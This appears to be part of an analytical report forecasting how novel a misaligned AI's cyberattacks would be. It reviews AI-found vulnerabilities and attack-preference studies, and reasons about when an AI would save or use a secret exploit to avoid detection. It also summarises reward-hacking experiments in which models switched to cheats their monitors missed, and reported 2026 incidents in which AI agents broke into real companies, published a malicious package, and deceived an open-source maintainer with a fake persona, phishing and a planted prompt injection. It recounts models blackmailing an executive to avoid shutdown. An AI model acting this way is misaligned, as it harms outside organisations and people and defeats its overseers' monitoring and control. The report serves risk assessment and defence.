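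Green's account is that the model succeeded by being thorough in a field that already had experts. Scientific American reports that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the approach the agents used for the Navier–Stokes proof. Neither case shows an AI combining distant fields that no human would have connected, so the evidence for breadth is weaker than the evidence for patience or parallel copies.

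### How new the results were

On the four-grade scale, the HAWK attack is a new instance. The experts who reviewed HAWK could have read that a symmetry of this type would be dangerous, and the only thing they didn't know was that HAWK had a usable one. Someone could argue that the attack is a new combination, since it joins several known tools. Calling it a new kind is hard to defend, because nobody modeling HAWK had treated the decisive step as harmless. The AES result ranks lower because it is a faster version of a method that researchers had been refining for years.

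Most of the zero-days that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory-safety flaws, the same broad type as Heartbleed. In a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the program copied data from the network into a space that was too small for it, which is one of the most familiar kinds of software error. The OpenBSD flaw was subtler because it involved both a missing check and a number so large that it wrapped round and changed sign, but textbooks cover both. These flaws are new instances of known kinds of error, and finding them was impressive mainly because so many people and tools had missed them for so long.

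The exploits come closer to being new combinations, but they join new instances of flaws in a familiar way. In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws to take full control of a machine, because one would not have been enough. Defenders had expected such chains. Linux hides where its code and data sit in memory so that an attacker with one flaw will usually need a second to find them.

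None of these results is a new kind of attack in the sense that Spectre was. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither search could easily have detected something like Spectre, which doesn't cause crashes. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety flaws, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically and partly because their team knew them well. Kim and colleagues counted a flaw only if it crashed Windows.

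In general, a thousand attempts are of little use unless something can recognise the one that worked, and it is hard to write an automatic check for a class of attack that nobody has imagined. Without such a check, people have to review the results themselves. The model took about a week to discover the improved AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. Green similarly complains that, in his own work with these models, they produce many results that look right but are misleading.

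A misaligned AI could test any kind of attack by trying it on the real system and seeing whether it got in. That would remove the need for a human expert, but every failed trial would give the defender a chance to notice.

Any grade is also provisional, because models are improving quickly. Carlini and colleagues asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The record up to the summer of 2026 consists of new instances, but it is weak evidence of what the next few models could find.

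### Which attacks AI agents choose

The evidence so far comes from people who asked a model to find something new. When agents can choose any attack, they appear more likely to use familiar ones.

*CyBiasBench* (Lim, Ju and colleagues, 2026) had five AI agents attack three web applications over 630 sessions. The researchers recorded the agents' web traffic and sorted the attacks into ten families, such as making a database run the attacker's commands or getting past a login. In the first 180 sessions the agents chose their attacks freely. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about three families in a typical session, and two-thirds of its attacks belonged to a single family. Claude Opus 4.5 tried nearly eight, with about a third of its attacks in the largest. Each agent kept much the same pattern however the researchers worded the task. A simple classifier could identify the agent from this pattern alone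 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

These preferences had little to do with which attacks worked. OpenAI's Codex concentrated on attacks that expose information and had the lowest success rate of the five agents. In the other 450 sessions, the researchers told each agent which attack family to concentrate on. Agents complied more when told to use a family they already used a lot, but a family's earlier success rate made no clear difference to compliance. On average, all five agents did worse when instructed than when they chose for themselves, some slightly and others markedly.

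This result counts against the idea that an AI would survey every option and take the best. An agent that knows how to try ten families of attack may still spend most of its effort on one or two out of habit. But the experiment covered only web attacks, and the models were already old by the end of 2026. It also could not have detected a new kind of attack, because Lim and colleagues excluded traffic that fitted none of the ten families from their main measures, since most of it was probably ordinary browsing.

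A system's habits can also come from what its developers reward. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) studies programs that automatically test AI agents for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Developers usually tune these programs to succeed as often as possible, so the programs tend to reuse the few techniques that work. AutoPI instead goes through a published catalogue of techniques and tries to make each one work. Against one openly available model, it succeeded at least once with more than 90 per cent of the catalogue's techniques, while none of the rival programs got above 65 per cent. The comparison may favour AutoPI, because the programs were scored on the same catalogue that guided its search.

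Damianakis and Psounis cite figures for another system, ASPIRE, that show the same trade-off. When ASPIRE only built on what had already worked, it had a success rate of 45.5 per cent and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it only explored, its success rate was lower, at 40 per cent, but it found 81 distinct vulnerabilities.

An agent trying to finish a task is more like the programs tuned for success, because it has no reason to explore once something works. An AI told to search widely, or whose first attempts had all failed, would be more like AutoPI. Even AutoPI stayed within a list that people had written, so it searched only known techniques.

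### What cheaper search changes

Search ability makes both known and new weaknesses easier to exploit. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known Linux flaws. The model picked out 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so an AI can often break into unpatched systems without finding a new flaw itself.

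If AI reduced the effort of every route by the same factor, the easiest route would stay the easiest. In the earlier example of the leaked password, the effort of the new exploit would have to fall by a factor of 200, with no reduction for the password, before the two took equal effort. Search could change the order only by helping with new attacks far more than with old ones. That might happen, since trying a password never took much of the effort in a break-in.

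A capable AI makes it cheaper to keep attacking when the easy routes are closed. A human attacker who finds no leaked password and no unpatched server will usually move on to another victim. For $20,000, an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview has a fair chance of finding flaws that decades of review had missed, and an AI with access to its developer's computers might not have to pay at all. This barely changes the forecast of about one in a hundred for ordinary companies, because they nearly always have an easier way in. Against a well-defended target, an AI that keeps trying is quite likely to use a new flaw of a known type. The chance of a new kind of attack also rises, but we can't tell how much from searches built to find familiar flaws.

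## Adjusting for what the AI wants and what it fears

An AI that could find new attacks might still prefer the old ones. The main reason to doubt this is that criminals may use cheap methods only because they want a profit, and a misaligned AI may not want one.

### How profit shapes crime

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) tried to explain why most internet users escape harm even though they neglect basic precautions. He divided attacks by how their cost grows with the number of victims. Spam is scalable because sending twice as many emails costs hardly any more, while an attack that needs work on each victim is not, because its cost doubles when the number of victims doubles.

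A criminal's income is the number of people reached, times the share who fall for the attack, times the average amount taken from each victim. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it cost about $2,800 to run. For the same money, a criminal who spent an hour on each person, at the US minimum wage, could reach 386 people, about 900,000 times fewer.

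Personal attention raises the success rate. In one experiment that Herley cites, 16 per cent of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72 per cent for one tailored to them. Even with this 4.5-fold increase, each victim of a targeted attack would have to be worth about 200,000 times as much to the criminal as a spammer's victim. A criminal can achieve this only by finding a few very valuable victims and recognising them in advance. Everyone else is safe from targeted attacks because they are not worth the effort.

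Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, adds that breaking into an account is often easier than getting the money out. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that the bank cannot recall. Thieves are limited more by how many mules they can recruit than by how many passwords they can steal.

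A misaligned AI with one important target has none of these problems. It already knows its target, does not need a return on each hour of work, and may have what it wants as soon as it gets in. It may also want things that no thief could sell, such as the answers to a test it is taking or control of the logs that record its actions. Criminals' lack of interest has protected such things until now, but it would not protect them from a misaligned AI.

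### Why cheap routes still attract

Profit explains which victims criminals choose and how much work they put into each one, but not why an attacker with several ways into the same system would take the harder one. The attacks that criminals neglect aren't especially new. Herley's examples include looking over someone's shoulder at a screen and answering a security question by finding out where the person went to school. An attacker that didn't need to make a profit could use more of these laborious but familiar methods before it had to invent anything.

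An AI agent that doesn't care about money still has to spend time and computing power on an attack, and it still risks discovery. Herley argues that if any attack were truly free, criminals would be using it against everyone all the time. In the earlier example, a leaked password took an expected ten hours to exploit and a new flaw took two thousand. An agent with a hundred hours of computing left would do better to try the password, whatever its goal.

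This reply is weaker when somebody else pays, because an agent given a generous budget by a company may have little reason to economise. It may then take the first route it thinks of, which in the web-attack experiments described earlier was usually a familiar one. An agent told to look for unknown flaws would be an exception.

State espionage teams support the reply, because they do not seek profit and still favour ordinary methods. So removing the profit motive should greatly raise the forecast for expensive, targeted attacks, but only slightly raise it for new kinds of attack.

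### Why fear of discovery works in both directions

Discovery is probably the most serious risk for a misaligned AI, since its developer could then shut it down, retrain it or close the route it was using. A new method of attack can help it avoid discovery. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) points out that antivirus programs that search for the signatures of known attacks cannot recognise an attack that uses an undisclosed flaw.

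However, novelty can attract attention. Most of the zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found reached only a few computers, and the researchers suggest that security software could treat rare files as suspicious. An agent that logs in with an employee's password leaves much the same record as the employee would, though a login from an unexpected machine or at a strange hour may expose it.

A new method also has to work. Suppose a stolen password works 90 per cent of the time, and defenders stop the intruder in 20 per cent of those cases. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. Suppose a new exploit works half the time on its first real use, and defenders stop it in only 5 per cent of those cases. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48 per cent. With these invented numbers, the exploit would be the better choice only if defenders stopped more than about 47 per cent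 of intruders who got in with a stolen password.

Rehearsal could make the exploit a better choice than the password. If the agent practised on a copy of the target until the exploit worked 90 per cent of the time, its chance of success would rise to about 86 per cent. An agent can easily get a copy of widely used software, but probably not of its own developer's private monitoring system. An AI that wants to avoid detection therefore has reason to prefer new methods mainly where it can test them in private and where defenders watch the ordinary routes closely.

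### How long a secret exploit lasts

An attacker who has found a zero-day can use it now or save it. The best figures on how long zero-days stay secret are old and describe human attackers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits and the flaws they used lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection.

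Bilge and Dumitras measured how long attacks stayed secret. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and looked up when those files had first appeared on any of 11 million real computers. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days.

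Using an exploit seems to shorten its life greatly, but the two figures come from different samples, so comparing them doesn't prove this. The 312-day figure may also be too low, because the method could not count attacks on flaws that were still secret when the study ended.

Both figures probably overstate how long an ordinary flaw would stay secret in 2026. As the previous section described, people with AI tools have been reporting the same Linux flaws within days of one another. A flaw that only a much better model could find might still stay secret for years.

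### When to use a secret exploit

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple model of the choice between using an exploit and saving it. The attacker has one exploit and decides each year whether to use it. The *stakes*, *s*, are what the attacker would gain by using it that year. The attacker knows this year's stakes, but for later years knows only how likely different stakes are.

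The exploit's *stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Its *persistence*, *P*, is the same chance if the attacker leaves it alone. The attacker chooses a *threshold*, *T*, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least that high. A low threshold means using the exploit often for small gains, while a high one risks the exploit ceasing to work before the attacker has used it.

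Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *G* the average gain when they do. Let *w* be the value today of a gain worth 1 next year, so that a perfectly patient attacker has a *w* of 1. The exploit's value, *V*, is then

*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*.

The first part covers the years when the attacker uses the exploit, gains *G* and may be able to use it again. The second covers the years when the attacker waits. Solving for *V* gives

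*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and an attack needs four secret flaws, as Stuxnet did. If each flaw has a 5.7 per cent chance of exposure in a year, independent of the others, then *P*, the chance that all four survive the year, is 0.943⁴, or about 0.8. Axelrod and Iliev assume for convenience that using an exploit halves its chance of survival, which makes *S* 0.4, and they set *w* at 0.9.

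With a threshold of 3, the attacker acts on four of the six rolls, so *q* is 2/3, and the average gain, *G*, is 4.5. The top of the fraction is 3 and the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24, or 0.52, so the exploit is worth 5.77. A threshold of 2 gives 5.75, a threshold of 4 gives 5.43, and waiting for a 6 gives 2.94, so the attacker should use the exploit whenever the stakes are 3 or more.

The table compares this case with three others. The first and last rows match values in Axelrod and Iliev's tables, and the middle two come from applying their equation to new numbers.

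| Attacker | *P* | *S* | *w* | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Perfectly patient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Perfectly patient, with an exploit that others rarely find | 0.95 | 0.4 | 1 | 5 |
| Likely to lose the exploit within a year | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 |

Perfect patience makes no difference in the second row, because the exploit may stop working while the attacker waits. Patience therefore helps an AI only if its exploit is likely to keep working.

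An AI can save an exploit for later only if the AI itself also lasts. An agent that loses its memory and access when its task ends has a persistence near zero, so it should use whatever it finds immediately. It should do the same if all its tasks matter about equally, because Axelrod and Iliev show that with constant stakes, the best policy is to use an exploit as soon and for as long as possible. Most agents in use in 2026 are probably closer to these cases than to a patient schemer, so if they had new methods, those methods should show up in everyday incidents.

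Waiting can also be expensive. RAND estimated in another report that keeping at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. Updates to the software they target can break them. Mobile phones received minor updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178 days.

Axelrod and Iliev predict that more bug-hunting will lower persistence and lead attackers to use their exploits sooner. This prediction fits new instances of known flaws, which AI tools are finding in large numbers. But a new kind of attack could have high persistence, because few people would be looking for it, and low stealth, because its first known use might prompt defenders everywhere to respond. Both properties favour waiting, as does the possibility of a rare occasion with enormous stakes.

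If an AI saved one method for an important occasion, that method would therefore most likely be a new kind of attack, and defenders would see no sign of it in routine incidents. Axelrod and Iliev similarly warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

This possibility should not carry too much weight, because real attackers do not always wait when waiting is the best choice under the model. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals to Japan during a dispute over a detained trawler captain. Axelrod and Iliev treat the ability to cut off these exports as a high-persistence, low-stealth resource that China used too early, since other countries then invested in their own production.

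The model also leaves out the attacker's other options. If a stolen password would achieve the same result, a patient attacker should save the secret exploit, even when the stakes are high.

### What training teaches a model to prefer

So far this report has assumed that the AI chooses its methods by weighing effort and risk. Training may also give it habits that such weighing would not produce. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat. Developers can respond by penalising the cheats they detect.

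Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains why this may fail. Suppose the system most prefers option *X*, and its developers add a penalty meant to rule out *X* and everything like it. The system may then choose *X′*, the option most similar to *X* that escapes the penalty. Companies sometimes respond to new laws similarly, by making the smallest change that technically complies.

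*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions for a system to respond to a forbidden option by finding a near-equivalent. The system must be searching for whatever achieves its goal. There must be too many options for anyone to list every near-equivalent of the forbidden one. And the system must lack a complete definition of what people want. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square is almost the centre, but nobody can be that sure about the options on a computer network.

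One possible solution is for the AI to generalise from examples of what is prohibited. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether enough examples would let a system infer the remaining prohibitions without learning to manipulate the people who supply them.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the best experimental test, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to reach a target by combining a list of numbers, using each one once. It submitted both its answer and the program that checked the answer, and it got full marks if the answer passed. It could therefore cheat by replacing the checker with one that always approved, deleting the rule about using each number once, or swapping the puzzle for an easier one.

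Ward and colleagues' monitor could detect only the first cheat. Without a penalty, the model learned to use that cheat in most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped using that cheat completely and instead deleted the rule about the numbers in about 26 per cent of attempts, but a developer who trusted the monitor would have seen no cheating. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

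Before reinforcement learning began, the model was already using both cheats, replacing the checker in 2.0 per cent of attempts and deleting the rule in 1.6 per cent. When the penalty removed its most common cheat, training strengthened the second most common.

In another part of the study, Ward and colleagues let the easy cheat keep earning full marks, but confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a set of added parameters that they could later remove. During training the model used the easy cheat in up to 38 per cent of attempts, and the undetected cheats never took hold. They suggest that once the easy cheat worked, the others offered little extra reward. This is the easiest-route argument again, applied to training.

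Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would have this effect, and they did not measure how often it happens in practice. But a second experiment had a similar result. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with three ways to fool the tests. When they blocked some of these, the models switched to whichever ones still earned a reward. Scoring the models on a complete set of tests suppressed the cheating, but it quickly resumed when the researchers restored the faulty tests.

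Penalties can work when the detector is good enough. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the puzzle that Ward and colleagues used, found that the model's true performance recovered and kept improving under a penalty. The results most likely differ because the interventions in *Countdown-Code* had some access to whether the model had really cheated, whereas Ward and colleagues deliberately gave their monitor a blind spot.

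Blocking one way to cheat can also lead a model back to honest work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), measures such as protecting the scoring system and restricting access to files cut cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of attempts, and the agents still completed about 83 per cent of their tasks. However, the benchmark tests finished models, which had no further training that could teach them another way to cheat.

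Developers can search for the replacements first. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes an agent used only to find ways to cheat in the model's training tasks. It found many that the developers had never seen during training, and they kept making fixes until it could find no more. A more capable model might still find others.

None of these experiments measures how new the replacement cheats are, but Liu, Mou and colleagues come closer in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). They trained a model to score well in 72 simulated systems of rules, such as financial regulations. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a rule against it and continued training. Thirty-two of the systems came from real regulations, with the amendments that had closed known loopholes removed. The model rediscovered about 61 per cent of those loopholes.

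Only 12.8 per cent of the model's distinct strategies in those 32 systems matched none of the known fixes. Even that figure may overstate novelty, because lawyers could already know a strategy that is missing from one regulation's history. But each new rule pushed the search towards subtler loopholes, so longer training might produce more new ones. The model may also have read about some of the historical loopholes, in which case it would be more inventive in unfamiliar territory than it appeared here.

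Training therefore seems to favour cheats that the developer's monitor misses, but these need not be new. A model that learned to avoid one company's detectors could, when deployed elsewhere, prefer some other misuse of its permissions that any competent security team might recognise. This preference would lead to new kinds of attack only if developers had blocked nearly every familiar cheat within the model's reach and cheating still brought more reward than doing the work.

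## Checking the forecast where an easy path was open

During 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the agents' tasks. The agents' developers had not intended this, so the break-ins give an early check on the forecast that, for ordinary companies, only about one attack in a hundred would use anything more novel than a new instance of a known type of flaw.

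Anthropic's four incidents are the best documented. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular, an outside testing firm, built around invented scenarios. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden data. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, because the company wanted to measure their full ability.

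Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of how readily the models attack outsiders, because a model that could solve its exercise had no reason to look elsewhere.

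In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its original search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. Anthropic reported on 9 September that this search found no other case as serious. But the search targeted models that had reached the internet, so it could have missed harm done in a way nobody had thought to look for.

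METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. The technical details here come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the problem was manageable.

### How the Claude models got in

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in an invented company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the invented company and found a real company with almost the same name. It broke in, downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account. The model attacked the same real company in three other runs.

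The exercise automatically shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other systems and got into one company's application by two standard methods. It read credentials from a debug page (technical information for programmers) that the company had left open to the public. It also used SQL injection, which means entering database commands in a field meant for ordinary text. The lowest grade fits the injection better than "new instance", even if nobody had reported that particular flaw before, because the mistake behind it is one of the best known in web programming and has a standard remedy.

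The earliest incident, which Anthropic found last, dates from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it got into an outside organisation's machine and found a file containing a password that gave it an administrator's powers. The password was an exposed credential, like the one in the sales agent's old script.

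Claude Mythos 5 took the most roundabout route. A document in its exercise said the invented company's employees would install a certain package, a bundle of ready-made code, from PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. No package of that name existed, so the model published a malicious one. The weakness was misplaced trust in a public repository. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials to the package, and the model used them to enter the firm's database.

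Every step of that attack had a known remedy, though the combination might look new because the model used a company's own security tool to reach it, with no prior information about the company. Security firms scan new packages because attackers have often published malicious ones, and leaving working credentials where untrusted code can read them is also a familiar mistake.

The model used its patience to persist with a tedious version of an old attack, although patience is supposed to lead an AI to new kinds. More than 1,300 of its 1,881 actions came between choosing the plan and publishing the package. It spent most of these trying to register the accounts it needed, and at one stage it searched for money to pay for a phone number. A human attacker might have given up out of boredom.

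In July Anthropic described the methods as basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints, which are parts of a service that answer requests without checking who sent them. It reported that Claude "did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities". The January incident was discovered after that statement, but it involved a password in a file, which is also a basic weakness.

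The models seem to have used basic methods because those methods were enough. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, at least for Mythos 5, because Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same series, had already found previously unknown flaws in software that experts had reviewed for decades.

Before the break-ins, Opus 4.7 had failed against its intended target, and two of the other models had lost theirs. Each then went after a different system that was easier to reach, which also fits how human intruders tend to behave.

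### Whether the models took their targets for real

People who design capture-the-flag exercises plant weaknesses for the players to find. A model that thinks everything it encounters is part of an exercise therefore has good reason to look for a planted weakness and little reason to invent an attack. If the Claude models really believed they were in an exercise, their choice of methods is weaker evidence about the methods an AI would choose in an attack it knew was real.

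In July, Anthropic thought the models had made an arguably reasonable mistake and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its mind over the next six weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, already counted the models' recklessness and biased reasoning as alignment problems. In September, Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

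The change is based partly on experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence as real after only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also reran the episode from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. With extra signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. Yet it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without those signs. It gave up that route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

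Opus 4.7 is more useful for checking the forecast, because it wrote plainly that the company's website was real and attacked it anyway. Its methods were no more inventive than those of the models that called their surroundings a simulation. But it usually assumed that the company had agreed to take part, so it may also have expected a puzzle with a planted solution.

Opus 4.7 held back much more often when access was forbidden. In reruns from the time of the attack, it acted against the company's site in about 69 per cent of cases. A record showing that the business was years old barely changed that figure, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut it to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material. An explicit ban from the person running the exercise cut the figure to zero.

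To see how common such behaviour is, Anthropic built simulated exercises that models could complete only by going outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor ran each exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
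|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models here, did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than the two older models. Whenever the two newest models did serious harm, they had written, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than they would be without an auditor trying to provoke misbehavior.

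These percentages measure willingness to do harm, not how inventive the harm was. The auditor built scenarios around the summer's incidents, so the harmful actions available were mostly ones that earlier models had taken. An 82 per cent rate is a reason to expect more incidents from a model like Mythos 5, but not a reason to expect new kinds of attack.

### The incidents at Google and Meta

Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May 2026, also during a capture-the-flag test run by Irregular. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that the test was apparently misconfigured and that the models reportedly retrieved no information. Menon, in *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, writes that the models got in by guessing passwords and using leaked logins, both of which exploit known weaknesses.

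Meta has revealed less. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The claim that the model also altered that company's internal systems comes from a report by The Information, a technology news outlet.

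Irregular was also running Meta's test. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes the firm denying that there was any "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". If the denial is accurate, the weakness was probably already known, or at most a new instance of a known type. But Irregular had its reputation to protect, and outsiders can't check its description without knowing what the weakness was.

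OpenAI says its models also reached the internet through a misconfigured Irregular test. This was separate from July's escape, in which OpenAI's agents used an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment. The Claude models didn't need such a flaw because their connection was already open.

### When the weakness is a person

An agent can also get in by persuading someone to let it in. The clearest real case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was testing seven models on simulated networks. It had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

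AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully separate, because some agents reused accounts that others had left behind.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded it could reach its target by infecting two open-source projects run by a real developer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the developer's email address used a domain name the agent had also found in records inside the test. The agent submitted an update containing hidden malicious code to one of the projects, a network-scanning program called myNetwork.

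Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent insisted that the update was harmless, then created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to support its claim and press the developer to accept the update. It also edited the update to make it look harmless. In a Reuters story republished by Carrier Management (2026), Demir recalled that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The developer rejected the update.

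The agent tried other ways to get its code accepted. It sent emails with malicious downloads to the developer and one other person to try to get credentials it could use to approve the update itself. It also wrote a post on the developer's other project containing a hidden prompt injection meant for the developer's AI coding assistant.

Fake supporters, phishing emails and poisoned updates all exploit known weaknesses. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a security researcher, told Reuters that hackers had tried at least once before to trick an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. Prompt injection is newer, but security researchers already knew it well.

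AISI's technical report, quoted in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, nevertheless describes the incident as the first time AISI had seen such severe, unprompted deception of a real person in the real world. It was new for an AI agent to choose to do this without anyone suggesting it, but someone defending an open-source project would have recognised every trick it used.

Cooperation between the agents is a better candidate for a higher grade. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted the projects, inviting other agents on the same challenge to work with it. The messages included instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. AISI was assessing these agents independently. Posting a public message and reading one are both harmless, but together they let one run help another. If AISI had not considered this combination, it was new to AISI.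 Even so, criminals have long used public websites to pass instructions to their malware, so a competent evaluator could have foreseen it.

A fault in the test probably encouraged the agents to break the rules. In some runs AISI had supplied the wrong instructions, so the agent concluded that the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also broke the rules in runs with the right instructions. An option to stop without penalty if the exercise was broken might have helped. When Anthropic reran its research model's incident with that option, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

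Models had already deceived people in laboratory tests. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models managed the email of an invented company and learned from it that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose him. Blackmail is an old crime, but the researchers had planted the secret and left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. The experiments showed that models would use a person's weakness when one was readily available, but not that they would prefer it to a technical route.

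Anthropic's simulations from 2026 included deceiving code reviewers, to reproduce what happened at AISI. In about a quarter of the runs in which Mythos 5 did serious harm, it wrote that the computer systems were real but the people were bots or actors. It did not write that both were real in any of the runs in which it did serious harm.

In the earlier experiments, the pattern was the opposite. Claude Opus 4, one of the models tested, blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test. The models and scenarios differ too much to show which pattern is typical, so it is unclear whether a model that was certain it faced a real person would be more or less likely to deceive them. The AISI incident doesn't resolve this, because the agent's reasoning treated the outside world as real at some points and as part of the test at others.

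### How far the incidents support the forecast

The method is publicly known for seven successful break-ins, Anthropic's four and Gemini's three. This count excludes the AISI agent, which failed to get its code accepted, and Meta's case, because Meta's account is too vague. None of the seven used anything more novel than a new instance of a known kind of weakness, and all probably relied only on weaknesses that were already known.

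Seven cases are too few to confirm a rate as low as one in a hundred. If one break-in in ten used something more novel, the chance of seeing none in seven cases would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. If the rate were one in a hundred, the chance would be about 93 per cent. The record is therefore roughly twice as likely under the lower rate.

Even that overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. One firm ran the exercises behind all seven break-ins, and a misconfigured connection contributed to each. Four of the attackers were Claude models, which probably behave similarly because of their training, and web-attack experiments found that each agent tends to use only a few families of attack. The seven cases may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

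Credentials seem to have mattered more to these agents than to human attackers. As far as the published accounts show, passwords or keys played a part in all seven cases, compared with 39 per cent of the human breaches in Verizon's data. The small sample may explain the difference, or exercises that train models to hunt for secrets may. Still, the difference suggests that passwords left in old scripts deserve more attention in planning for a misaligned agent than the human figures alone would indicate.

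The models broke into systems because they were instructed to attack, so the incidents can't show how often an agent with an ordinary job, like the sales agent, would do so. But Anthropic believes that security exercises push models towards persistence and creativity, and these models still used basic methods, even with many hours to work and no filters on hacking. An agent preparing a sales report would have less reason to be inventive.

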